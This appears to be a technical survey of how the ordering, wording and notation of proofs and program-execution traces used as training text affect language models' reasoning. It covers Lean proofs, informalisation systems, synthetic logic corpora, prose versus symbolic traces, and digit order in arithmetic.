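The order of a proof's steps determines which ones a model can use to predict the next. An, Imani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, using proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check. A Lean proof is a series of commands called *tactics*. Each tactic changes the proof state, which lists the known facts and remaining goals.

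Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on 20,000 proofs of three to five tactics in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "and" and "implies". One copy was trained on the proofs in their original order and another on the same proofs with the steps reversed. On 1,000 new theorems, training on the original order improved the proof success rate by 11 percent compared with the reversed order. The advantage was 20 percent when only the tactics, not the intermediate states, had to be right. Lean tactics often replace a goal with simpler ones, so the original order already works largely backwards from the goal. The result therefore supports writing steps in the order the prover takes them, but it doesn't show that premises should come before goals.

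The effect was much larger when the models had to multiply two four-digit numbers and write out the working. Models trained on texts that gave the answer first and then the working in reverse solved none of the test problems, even with a million training examples. This isn't very surprising, because they had to write the answer before any of the working.

An and colleagues also found that models trained on reversed text were slow to learn an easy step. The original working starts by splitting up a number, for example 2345 into 2 × 1000 + 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 5. They think the models first tried to predict this split from the later steps, which now came before it.

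The researchers argue that textbooks often have a similar problem. To show that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive, a textbook might rewrite it as x² + 4x + 4 + 1, then as (x + 2)² + 1, and only then point out that a square is never negative. A reader who knows from the start that the proof needs a square can see why 5 becomes 4 + 1. They found nine such proofs in two chapters of a graduate analysis textbook, about one in six of the non-trivial proofs there. But they trained only on artificial proofs, so we don't know how much reordering textbook proofs would help.

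### Labels, restatement and step size

A label such as "from 4 and 3" is short, but the model has to find and read both lines. The model can also cite something that doesn't exist. In *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, the model sometimes wrote steps such as "int1 & int2 -> hypothesis" when the text did not yet contain the intermediate conclusion int2, and a program had to filter these steps out.

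If each step restates the facts it needs, the model doesn't have to search for them earlier in the proof. An early example, *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020), trained models on about 3 million steps from the library of Metamath, a very simple formal system. Each training example contained one complete goal and the step that dealt with it. The model never had to look back at earlier steps because a separate program stored the proof tree. *ProofWala* (2025) does something similar for the proof languages Lean and Rocq by recording the goals before and after each tactic. This makes the text longer, because the goals can take up far more room than a line number.

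Mathematicians write much less than a formal proof requires. *NATURALPROOFS* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2021) collected about 32,000 proofs from websites and textbooks. The proofs averaged 25 lines and cited other theorems or definitions fewer than six times. Readers, and models trained on such text, have to supply the other reasons themselves.

Step size also varies between formal systems. Polu and Sutskever estimate that a Metamath proof is 10 to 20 times as long as its informal version, compared with one to three times for Lean. Small steps are simple to check, but they make proofs longer and can be hard to find. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, a Metamath proof splits the goal into 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. Checking this takes one substitution, but the goal doesn't mention 4 + 1, so the model has to come up with it.

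### From proof to prose

Programs have been turning formal proofs into English since the 1970s. Chester's EXPOUND (1976) put the steps in a suitable order and then translated each one with a fixed template, according to Huang, in *Planning Argumentative Texts*. Huang's own system from the 1990s, PROVERB, planned the whole text before it produced sentences. It worked as follows:

1. If part of the proof matched a known pattern, PROVERB used a ready-made plan for it. For a proof by cases, it showed that one of the cases must hold and then treated each in turn.
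2. It usually presented shorter branches before longer ones, so that readers didn't have to remember an unfinished branch for long.
3. Where no plan applied, it preferred the next statement that had most in common with the last one and introduced no new objects.
4. It then chose which reasons to mention, and a separate generator produced the sentences.

PROVERB wrote, for example, "Since a is an element of U, a is an element of F". The proof also needs F to contain all of U, which PROVERB left out. Huang still found the output too tedious compared with textbooks, mainly because the program couldn't distinguish crucial steps from details.

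Fixed wording can also refer to things the text hasn't introduced. In 2002, *Bootstrapping Lexical Choice via Multiple-Sequence Alignment* compared a traditional generator with a system that learned its wording from 30 proofs and 83 human descriptions of them. The traditional generator's output included "the goal becomes" without first stating the goal.

*Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes Informath, a rule-based system that uses grammars to translate formal mathematics into English, French, German and Swedish. Its rules cover the whole formal language, so they can't make up content as a language model can, but they can produce ambiguous sentences. For example, "it is not the case that n is odd and n is prime" could mean that n isn't both, which Informath can write as "it is not the case that n is odd and prime", or that n is prime but not odd, which it can write as "n is not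 odd and is prime". If training text doesn't make this distinction, two different logical steps can look identical to the model. Informath can translate statements well, but Ranta describes its treatment of proofs as largely unfinished.

The newest method is to have a language model rewrite the formal proof in prose. *AIProver* (2026) explains why this is much more reliable than translating prose into formal language. A formal proof contains every assumption and names every fact it uses, so the model only has to express information that is already there. Prose leaves out assumptions, which the model would have to guess. The typical errors in rewriting formal proofs are omissions and paraphrases that change the meaning.

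### Informalising Lean proofs step by step

*Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) combines templates with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The model first writes a plain description of every theorem and definition in Lean's mathematics library. For each tactic in a proof, a program then selects a handwritten template, such as "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]". The model fills the slots using the descriptions and the proof states before and after the tactic.

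This produces one explanation per step. The method then follows the structure of the proof to summarise these explanations. For example, in a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, three rewriting steps establish an intermediate equation. The model condenses these steps into a short proof of that equation, which becomes part of the summary of the whole proof.

To check fidelity, one of the researchers graded 1,242 steps from 38 proofs by hand. The table shows the percentage of steps in each category. The few remaining steps still contained Lean code.

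| Templates | Library descriptions | Correct | Wrong | Missing information | Unnecessary information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89.1 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Yes | No | 83.1 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| No | Yes | 54.0 | 2.5 | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| No | No | 53.2 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 24.5 |

Templates made the biggest difference because they forced the model to include the right information and little else, but they also roughly doubled the share of false explanations. Hattrori and colleagues explain that without templates the model mentions fewer specific variables and theorems, so it has fewer chances to get them wrong.

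To evaluate the summaries, they listed 108 key points in 17 textbook proofs and counted how many each version captured, with half marks for partial matches. Summarising along the proof's structure scored 0.857, and summarising all the steps at once scored 0.833. That difference is tiny, but four of the 17 summaries made all at once had serious logical problems or reasoning that wasn't in the original. None of the summaries that followed the proof's structure deviated significantly from the original.

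These summaries are meant for human readers and deliberately leave out trivial steps. A model learning to carry out the proof from them must do each omitted step without writing it down, so the unsummarized explanations are probably better training material.

### Checking the wording

Manual grading doesn't scale to millions of steps. *AIProver* uses a second language model as a judge to compare each prose version with the Lean original. The writing model revises its text until the judge accepts it, and people review any versions that never pass. The judge can also make mistakes.

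Another option is to translate the prose back into formal language. *ITPEval* (2026) translated theorem statements from prose to formal language, back to prose and into formal language again. With Lean, only about 11% of the outputs passed the checker at either formalisation step. A pass shows only that the statement is well formed, and its meaning may still differ from the original.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned an incorrect prose proof into a correct Lean proof. The model repaired the argument while translating it, so the successful Lean check was not evidence that the prose proof was correct.

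### Synthetic deduction corpora

Researchers who need many proofs often generate the problems too. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, from 2020 to 2022, express each rule with a template such as "Every A is B". PrOntoQA uses invented concepts so that a model can't answer from general knowledge. FLD, a later corpus, fills its sentences with random words, so a wormhole might "shine chemoimmunology". The tests below use FLD problems with up to 19 reasoning steps.

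*Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) aims for more natural text in its corpus, ProverQA. For each problem, a language model first invents a short background story. A program then builds the logic backwards from the goal. It picks a rule that leads to the goal, the theorem prover Prover9 calculates which facts make the rule work, and the process repeats for each of those facts. Finally, the language model words the facts and rules to fit the story. It also decides whether a rule makes sense for everyone. For example, "Everyone is either a musician or a poet" conflicts with common sense, so the rule is changed to apply to a single character.

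The prover guarantees the logic of the formulas, but not that the model words them correctly. Still, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on ProverQA also improved on other logic tests, and did significantly better than the same model trained on existing first-order logic corpora. ProverQA differs from those corpora in both its wording and its more varied rules, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

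### FOL-Traces

For *FOL-TRACES*, Lee, Liaw and Yogatama (2025) generated 7.4 million examples, or about 3.5 billion tokens. A program builds a random formula from "and", "or", "not" and "implies". SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, then simplifies it one step at a time, and each intermediate formula becomes a line of the trace. For example, "not (α or β)" becomes "not α and not β". Finally, GPT-4o replaces the abstract symbols with meaningful names, giving "¬(Sunny(x) ∨ Breezy(x))" and "¬Sunny(x) ∧ ¬Breezy(x)", but the traces remain formulas.

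This design avoids the problem of citation, because each line depends only on the one before it. But it leaves out much of what makes proofs hard, since a model never has to choose between several premises or combine two distant lines.

Lee and colleagues tested five existing models without training them on the corpus. When asked to fill in a hidden part of a formula, the models averaged 45.7% accuracy, and the best, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 76%. When asked to write the last two steps of a trace, they averaged 27%, with a best score of 48%. SymPy checked whether the models' steps were logically equivalent to the correct ones, which is a lenient test for a simplification task because a model could pass by repeating the previous line. These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

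To check that a model can learn from the corpus, they also trained one with 125 million parameters from scratch and had it judge whether new formulas were true or false. Its accuracy was 76% on the simplest formulas and 92% on the most complex. We would expect the opposite if it were working out the truth values, so it may have relied on a shortcut.

### Natural language or symbols

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, compared styles of training text directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 9,500 FLD problems with up to 15 steps and 3,200 PrOntoQA problems with three steps. They wrote the solutions in four styles:

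- Natural language repeats the wording of the problem.
- Structured symbols define a letter for each object and property, translate all the facts into formulas and then reason with the formulas.
- Filtered symbols do the same, but only with the facts that the proof needs.
- Direct symbols use formulas without defining the letters.

All four styles label their steps. One line in the natural-language style is "fact3 & assump1 -> int1: This wormhole shines chemoimmunology and this is catadromous", and the symbolic version of that line derives "int1: A(a) ∧ B(a)" from the same two sources. The experiment therefore compares ways of writing the statements and doesn't test prose without labels.

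The table shows the accuracy of the Llama model in percent. FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval are logic tests that weren't part of the training data.

| Training text | FLD, all | FLD, 16–19 steps | PrOntoQA | FOLIO | Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 25.5 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 40.5 |
| Natural language | 67.5 | 46.0 | 99.6 | 57.1 | 71.3 |
| Structured symbols | 63.2 | 58.5 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 59.7 |
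| Filtered symbols | 66.7 | 62.5 | 91.0 | 54.7 | 50.8 |
| Direct symbols | 52.8 | 27.5 | 98.8 | 48.3 | 53.9 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that natural language generalises best. For new kinds of problems, the evidence comes mostly from Multi-LogiEval, where natural language led by more than 11 points. On FOLIO, which has only 203 problems, the gap between natural language and structured symbols is too small to mean much. The pattern for Qwen is similar but weaker. Natural language reached 64.3% on Multi-LogiEval, compared with 57.7% to 61.0% for symbols, but on FOLIO a prompting method reached 69.1% and beat every fine-tuned version. Zhou and colleagues suggest that natural language works better because models have already seen so much of it. Another likely reason is that the symbolic styles also require the model to translate the problem.

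Models trained on structured symbols took smaller steps than models trained on natural language. Llama used exactly one rule in every step in 24.7% of its solutions after training on symbols and 13.0% after training on natural language, and Qwen did so in 19.8% and 8.5%. Llama produced more solutions in which every step was valid after training on natural language (40.9% versus 35.0%), but Qwen produced more after training on symbols (35.3% versus 27.6%). GPT-4.1-mini did this grading, and it was right more than 98% of the time on 200 steps that the researchers checked.

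The models also seem to depend on the steps they write. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the final answer from a model's activations partway through a proof. Fine-tuning hardly changed how early the classifier could do this, so the improvement probably came from the written steps rather than from computing the answer earlier.

The ranking reversed for Llama on problems with 16 to 19 steps, longer than any in training. Filtered symbols reached 62.5% and natural language only 46.0%. The answer to each of these problems is either "proved" or "disproved", so guessing would score about 50%, and the best result is only moderately above that. For Qwen, natural language stayed ahead, with 52.5% compared with 45.0% for the best symbolic style.

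Llama may have done better with symbols because a formula is easier to match to an earlier line. In Zhou and colleagues' printed example, "not catadromous" always has the same form in the symbolic solutions, while the natural-language solution has "not catadromous" in one line and "non-catadromous" in the next. In a long proof, the model has to recognise many such pairs as the same property. But the same reasoning should apply to Qwen, which did worse with symbols, so the base model may matter as much as the style.

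## Symbols, templates or prose

Zhou and colleagues concluded that proofs in natural language make better training text than proofs in symbols, though one model did better with symbols on the longest proofs. Computer programs allow a much larger test of the same question, because a debugger can record what any working program does, line by line, and a template or a language model can then reword the record.

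### Three levels of wording

Euclid's method is a four-line Python program:

```
1  def gcd(a, b):
2      while b > 0:
3          a, b = b, a % b
4      return a
```

In line 3, the % sign stands for the remainder. For the input 48 and 18, a trace could describe the first execution of line 3 in any of these ways:

| Level | Where the wording comes from | The step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | The debugger's output format | line 3: a, b = b, a % b … a = 18 … b = 12 |
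| Fixed template | A pattern that a person writes once and a program fills in | Line 3 changes a from 48 to 18 and b from 18 to 12. |
| Free prose | A language model that reads the log and rewrites it | 48 divided by 18 leaves 12, so the next pair is 18 and 12. |

To predict the raw log, a model has to find 48 and 18 in earlier lines and interpret % as the remainder operation. The template repeats the old values but doesn't name the operation. The prose version names the operation and leaves out the variable names.

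Templates don't have to be sentences. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a method for rewriting code into training data, uses lines that consist of the word TRACE, the type of event, the place in the code and the program's state, separated by colons. There are seven types of event, including inputs, branches and errors. To ensure that each trace belongs to its program, the pipeline runs every file three times and discards those whose traces are empty or differ between runs, which removes about three quarters of the files.

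With a raw log or a template, the same run always produces the same text. A model that rewrites the log can change the wording, the number of steps in each sentence and what it explains.

### The case for each

Supporters of prose make three claims:

- Pretrained models already predict ordinary language well, so they have less to learn from a prose trace.
- Training on raw logs can damage a model's other skills.
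- Prose can explain the purpose of a step and summarise repetitive ones.

The case for symbols also rests on three claims:

- Symbolic traces are shorter.
- They are unambiguous.
- A program can check them.

None of these claims settles the matter, because a short, checkable trace is of little use if the model can't learn from it, and so is fluent prose that describes the wrong steps.

### How logs become prose

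In *CWM* (2025), Meta researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter code model on both kinds of trace. They began with traces of more than 120 million Python functions, which alternate between the executed line and the local variables, with an ellipsis in place of any value that hasn't changed. They then had Qwen3-32B, an open model, rewrite some of these as 75 million prose traces of standalone functions. They hoped that prose would make it easier for the model to apply what it learned to other tasks. Because the model trained on both forms, readers can't tell from its scores which one helped.

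Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, used a similar method but concentrated on prose:

1. They collected Python functions from public repositories and solutions to programming-competition problems, along with inputs for each.
2. They ran the programs and recorded the variables, leaving out any run with more than 10,000 events.
3. Qwen3-32B received the code, the input and the log, and explained the execution with specific values. The prompt warned that the code might have bugs and not do what its names suggest.
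4. The model also wrote down the function's output. If this didn't match the real output, the researchers threw the explanation away.

This left about 80 million explanations of ordinary functions and 115,000 of competition solutions.

Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, used only about 15,000 examples, taken from educational Python programs. They recorded the runs with Snoop, a Python debugging tool, and left out logs of more than 300 lines. Their translator was also Qwen3-32B, which they told to use the exact values from the log, write no code and pretend that it had traced the program itself.

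Jung and colleagues checked the translations with two language models. One compared the final answers with the correct ones, and the other, OpenAI's o3, looked for errors in the steps of 200 examples. They ran the same checks on CodeI/O, a method in which Qwen3-32B reasons about the code without seeing a log. The translated logs had the right answer in 98.3% of cases and correct steps in 91.5%, compared with 87.3% and 73.0% for CodeI/O. Access to the log therefore cut the share of examples with faulty steps by about two thirds.

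Neither group's check establishes that the text follows the run. One printed example from Maimon and colleagues explains a function that finds the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The explanation covers the first two rounds of the loop correctly, then combines the other three into one item, which wrongly describes the previous total as having grown by 1 when it had stayed at 1 throughout. The example passed the filter because its final answer is right.

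An example from Jung and colleagues may be a more serious case. The task is to find the last person left in a circle of 17 when every third person drops out. According to the CodeI/O text, the program removes people from a list one at a time. The translated log uses a textbook formula and correctly arrives at position 11. If the CodeI/O text describes the program accurately, the translator replaced the program's algorithm, and the translated log isn't a valid trace of that program, even though a judge looking for mistakes would find none.

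### What training on prose achieved

Jung and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on several versions of their data. The table gives accuracy in percent, with averages over seven tests of coding, mathematics, science and general reasoning. The last two columns show two of the mathematics tests.

| Training text | 4B, average | 8B, average | 4B, LiveBench maths | 4B, MATH-500 |
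|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 58.2 | 59.5 | 86.4 |
| Solution code only | 47.2 | 45.7 | 33.1 | 82.4 |
| Raw logs | 36.4 | 41.7 | 3.1 | 84.8 |
| CodeI/O reasoning | 56.9 | 57.8 | 62.7 | 86.6 |
| Logs rewritten as prose | 58.5 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 86.4 |

The raw logs did a lot of damage, which supports the claim about other skills, but the damage was uneven. The 4B model's score fell from 59.5% to 3.1% on one mathematics test and by less than two points on the other. A model that had forgotten mathematics would do badly on both, so the 4B model may instead have stopped reasoning or answering in the way that the first test requires. Jung and colleagues don't investigate this.

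The training mix probably matters too. These models trained only on logs, whereas CWM trained on structured traces alongside a lot of other material and then went through further training. CWM scored 96.6% on MATH-500, so symbolic traces don't have to ruin a model, although its later training may have repaired some damage.

The gains from prose were modest, averaging 1.8 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger one. The comparison with CodeI/O is the most informative. Because the same model wrote both sets of prose, the advantage of 1.6 and 3.7 points must come mostly from what the text contained. Jung and colleagues' translations also suited the models they trained better than raw logs did, since the translator belonged to the same Qwen family.

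Maimon and colleagues report much larger gains on the skill their traces teach directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on mathematical and programming solutions, with or without the prose traces. On CruxEval-O, a test of predicting what short Python functions return, the traces raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 37.5% to 68.0% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 48.5% to 75.5%.

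They then trained both versions with outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the output of competition programs. The traces still helped, but less than before. The larger model scored 79.7% with them and 75.7% without on one set of programs, and 77.3% with them and 71.8% without on another. For the smaller model, the gaps were 9.3 and 13.5 points. These programs are harder than those in CruxEval-O, so reinforcement learning isn't the only reason the traces helped less.

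After fine-tuning, scores on three code-writing tests moved by less than one point, and scores on school mathematics problems fell by 1.6 and 1.9 points. So prose traces can teach a model to predict program outputs with little effect on these other skills. The experiment doesn't show that prose is better than symbols for this, because Maimon and colleagues didn't train a model on the original logs.

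### Are symbols shorter, clearer and easier to check?

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, wrote out executions in several formats for the task of repairing faulty programs. One format puts variable values into the code as comments. Two others list the values separately, and one of these lists only the values that change. The last is a line-by-line description in prose, which they produced in two versions.

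The training set had 12.5 million tokens without traces. The symbolic formats added 7 to 11 million, and prose added about 20 million, roughly two to three times as many. This fits the claim that symbols are shorter, at least for short runs described line by line. Prose can be shorter when a program repeats a loop a thousand times, because one sentence can summarise the loop, while a full log must list every round.

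Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that no format was consistently best. On a repair test of 378 problems, the best prose format beat training without traces by at most 1.4 percentage points, or about five problems. But each question included a trace of what a faulty program had done, and the models only had to write a corrected program. Because they never had to produce a trace themselves, the experiment gives little evidence about which format is easiest to write.

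The other two claims hold up better, with some qualifications. A log line gives the exact variable and value, and a program can compare it with a fresh run. Prose needs a judge, and the judge's review can be limited, as when o3 checked only 200 of the roughly 15,000 examples in Jung and colleagues' data for errors in reasoning. An exact log line can still be hard to use, because a reader who sees "a = 18" also needs to know which line of code was running to understand why a changed.

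### Learning from bug reports

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026), a study of the C programming language, gives the strongest evidence for keeping a program's original output. The study used a tool called Soteria for *symbolic execution*, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns instead of running it on particular ones. Soteria follows each possible path through the code and tracks the conditions that lead there, so it can prove that a bug occurs on every possible input.

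Bayer and colleagues ran Soteria on about a million C files and got 34,000 usable traces. They kept only the 3,208 in which Soteria had proved a bug of this kind. They then trained Qwen3-8B to predict these traces as plain text, without questions or answers, for about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

The test used 500 tasks from a competition for program-checking tools. In each task, the model had to decide whether a C program had a certain property, such as always finishing. Half of the programs violated the property. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each half.

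| Training text | Chain of thought | Property violated | Property holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 49.4 | 90.7 |
| None | Yes | 48.0 | 85.4 |
| The C files without traces | No | 40.2 | 87.4 |
| Traces in HTML | No | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Traces in HTML | Yes | 67.3 | 78.0 |
| Traces in plain text | No | 53.7 | 71.6 |
| Traces in plain text | Yes | 33.2 | 54.6 |
| Traces rewritten as prose | No | 21.5 | 28.9 |

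Chain of thought alone slightly reduced the detection of violations, the HTML traces alone improved it by 7.3 points, and the two together improved it by 17.9 points. With the traces alone, the model had mostly become more likely to report a problem. It also became 10.7 points worse at recognising sound programs, so its average accuracy fell slightly.

Even with the combination, average accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, because the model often ran out of tokens before answering, which Bayer and colleagues counted as wrong. When the trained model did finish, it correctly judged 77.1% of the violations and 90.8% of the sound programs, compared with 50.8% and 91.2% for the original model. These figures may overstate the trained model's accuracy, since the programs on which it ran out of tokens could be the harder ones.

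Training on the C files alone made detection worse, so the traces must have contributed something beyond more practice with C. Detection fell to 39.9% when the model was trained on all 34,495 traces, including those without bugs. The training data may overlap with the test, since Bayer and colleagues didn't remove duplicates and one of the training programs they print uses a helper function from the competition. But training on the C files would have exposed the model to the same programs, and that model did worse.

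Training on prose worked very badly. Bayer and colleagues had a stronger language model write step-by-step analyses of the code from Soteria's output, and the model trained on them got only 25.2% of all tasks right. It gave no readable verdict in 62% of tasks, but when it did give one, it was right about two thirds of the time, not far below the original model. Prose training therefore seems to have disrupted how the model answers more than how it judges programs. Written analyses, unlike HTML logs, look much like the model's own answers, so training on them may change how it writes those answers. Bayer and colleagues don't test this explanation.

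The results with chain of thought also show that a model's later reasoning can take a different form from its training text. In one example from the paper, the trained model finds a loop that reads one element past the end of an array, an error the original model misses. It reasons in ordinary sentences, without any of Soteria's notation, but the training still seems to have helped.

### What else changes in a rewrite

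Comparing a log with its prose version rarely isolates the effect of the wording. Suppose a model rewrites the Euclid log as "three divisions bring the remainder to zero, and the last divisor is 6". The new text is shorter, combines three steps into one and leaves out all the intermediate pairs. If a model learned less from it, the cause could be the length, the step size, the missing numbers or the wording.

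| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed besides the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, raw logs and prose | Programs and base model | Length, step size, added explanations |
| Jung and colleagues, CodeI/O and prose from logs | Programs, base model and the writer of the prose | Accuracy of the steps |
| Wang and colleagues, logs and prose | Programs and base models | Length, added explanations |
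| Bayer and colleagues, HTML and plain text | Traces and base model | Markup and length |
| Bayer and colleagues, HTML and prose | Base model and tool | Length, step size, added explanations, notation |

HTML and plain text contain almost the same information, but in the Bayer comparisons their results differed by 34 points with chain of thought and only slightly without it. Markup alone can therefore make a large difference, so we can't attribute the failure of prose to its use of words.

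A sentence template would be a natural control because it can keep the steps of the log while changing the words, but none of the comparisons in the table includes one that does this. Hattrori and colleagues found that templates greatly improved the accuracy of explanations of Lean proofs, but they didn't train a model on those explanations.

### Code against language

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, asked a related question about models without extra training. Language models often do better when they write a program and a computer runs it than when they reason in words. This could be because code is a better way to express a solution, or simply because computers don't make arithmetic mistakes. To separate the two, Tong and colleagues compared three methods:

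- **Language:** the model reasons in words and gives an answer.
- **Simulated code:** the model writes a Python program and then works through it in words.
- **Executed code:** a computer runs that same program.

Six models attempted 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, such as sorting, arithmetic and finding routes. They got 17.2% right when reasoning in language, 17.4% when simulating code and 48.8% when a computer ran the code. The difference between language and simulated code was 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. On 33.1% of attempts, running the program gave the right answer but the model's simulation of it didn't. The reverse happened on 1.6%.

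Tong and colleagues conclude that reliable execution accounts for the advantage. This is convincing for their setting, but the result is narrower than the question in their title. The experiment tests whether writing a program first helps. It doesn't compare symbolic traces with verbal ones, because a program isn't a trace, and in the simulated-code method the model still wrote the steps of the run in words. Both methods that didn't run code on a computer therefore produced prose.

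The scores were also very low. On ten of the 40 tasks, all three methods, including executed code, got nothing right, so those tasks can't show a difference between them. Newer models did better in a smaller test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 42.6% with language, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. Claude Opus 4.6 got 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but Tong and colleagues scored only 158 of its 350 simulated-code attempts, compared with 330 for language. The apparent 20-point advantage of simulated code over language may come from the unscored attempts.

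Tong and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that code should be at least as good as language. They model the reader of a text as a linear predictor, whose expected squared error is

error = E + vᵀ Σ v

Here E, which is the same for both forms, is the error in using the information that determines the answer. The vector v contains the predictor's weights on irrelevant features of the wording, and the matrix Σ describes how much those features vary. Tong and colleagues assume that prose varies in all the ways that code does and in further ways that have nothing to do with the answer. The second term is then at least as large for prose as for code, so code can't do worse.

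The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The formula doesn't include pretraining, so it can't represent the main argument for prose, which is that models have learned it better. Tong and colleagues present the formula mainly as an aid to intuition.

They also had models translate their programs back into prose and added that prose to the question. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy was 32.7% with the question alone and 55.7% with the model's own verbal reasoning. With translated programs, it ranged from 42.4% to 50.0%, depending on how many examples the translator saw. One likely reason the translations helped less than the original reasoning is that verbal reasoning includes results worked out for the particular problem, while a translated program contains only the method.

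### The same computation in more words

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, control for content more strictly than the other studies. They test in two ways whether longer text helps when the reasoning stays the same.

For one test, they used only what the models wrote naturally. They sampled many answers to each question from 25 models and paired a short answer with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model compared the plans after a program hid the numbers. Matching matters because models tend to write more when they struggle, which makes length look harmful. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 before matching and about zero afterwards.

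On MATH-500, the longer answers of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate than the shorter ones, a negligible difference. For five models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model, the longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate. Wang and Reid found that restating and elaborating in the extra text made no difference to whether the longer answer did better, but checking results did. Two answers with the same plan can therefore differ in content, and the gain seems to have come from that difference.

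For the other test, they had models write a concise and a verbose version of a solution. They represented the calculations as a graph of dependencies, with nodes such as "12 + 8 = 20", and kept the rewrites that passed a check against the original. Then they replaced the numbers with placeholders, so that the model couldn't copy the answer, and had it complete the solution.

The verbose versions usually did better by 1 to 4 points, but the result depended on the checker. A statistical classifier that uses the graph and the length of the text accepted far fewer verbose rewrites than concise ones, while a language-model judge accepted more. On the five benchmarks where both checkers were available, verbose text helped under both in 12 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. So even here, the computation was only approximately the same across versions.

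Length alone had little effect on accuracy. When Wang and Reid padded the concise version with fluent text that contained no reasoning, accuracy changed by −2.5 to 4.9 points across six models. Accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with real reasoning of similar length than with the padded text. Wei and colleagues similarly found that a row of dots couldn't replace the reasoning in a prompt.

The quality of the wording may matter, but the evidence is weaker. Verbose rewrites by Qwen3-32B often helped other models more than their own verbose rewrites did. On school mathematics problems, OLMo-2-7B gained 4.1 points from Qwen's versions and 0.6 from its own. But Qwen's versions were typically 17% to 45% longer, and Wang and Reid acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the effect of wording from that of length. They also tested the models without further training. A wordier explanation of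 addition helps little if a model already knows how to add, but a model learning an unfamiliar algorithm from traces might need one.

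## Delimiters, step markers and token order

The HTML tags that seemed to help Bayer and colleagues' model are *delimiters*, strings that mark where a step, field or phase begins or ends. Delimiters can do four jobs in a trace:

| Job | Effect on the next token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End a step | The model can tell a finished result from a partial one | A line break after each move |
| Provide an address | Attention can find one earlier item by its label | A letter in front of each digit |
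| Signal a change of phase | The next tokens come from a different part of the procedure | A word for "conflict", "backtrack" or "goal reached" |
| Split the text into tokens | Different characters end up in the same token | The commas in 11,831,536 |

A marker often does more than one of these jobs. For example, a line number ends one step and gives the next an address. The parent pointers in a search log are addresses for whole states. This overlap makes it hard to tell why a marker helps. Addition is a good place to start because the steps are simple and researchers can change one feature of the text at a time.

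### Adding from the last digit

Suppose a model has to complete 57 + 68 = 125, with one token per digit. To write the 2, it has to know that 7 + 8 carries a 1, although it hasn't written the digit for that column yet. The first digit can also depend on the last column, since 57 + 42 is 99 but 57 + 43 is 100. In a long sum, a carry can travel through every column.

Written from the last digit, the answer to 57 + 68 is 5, 2, 1. The 5 depends only on 7 and 8, and the 2 depends on 5, 6 and the carry. If the trace includes "write 5, carry 1", the model can copy the carry. Otherwise, it can work out the carry from the previous column. Two digits that add up to 10 or more always carry, and two that add up to 8 or less never do. If they add up to 9, they carry only when the answer digit for that column is 0. Each new digit therefore depends on at most five earlier ones, however long the numbers are.

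In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved that any method that writes the highest digit first needs every input digit from the start. They then trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of up to three digits, using one token per character.

| Training text | Characters per example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | about 14 | Just over 85% correct after 10,000 examples |
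| Answer reversed | about 14 | Almost perfect after more than 4,000 |
| Short scratchpad with digits and carries | about 64 | Perfect after 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | about 281 | Perfect after 1,000 |

With more detailed text, the model needed fewer examples but more text in total. The detailed scratchpads came to about 281,000 characters, the short ones to 128,000 and the reversed sums to around 60,000.

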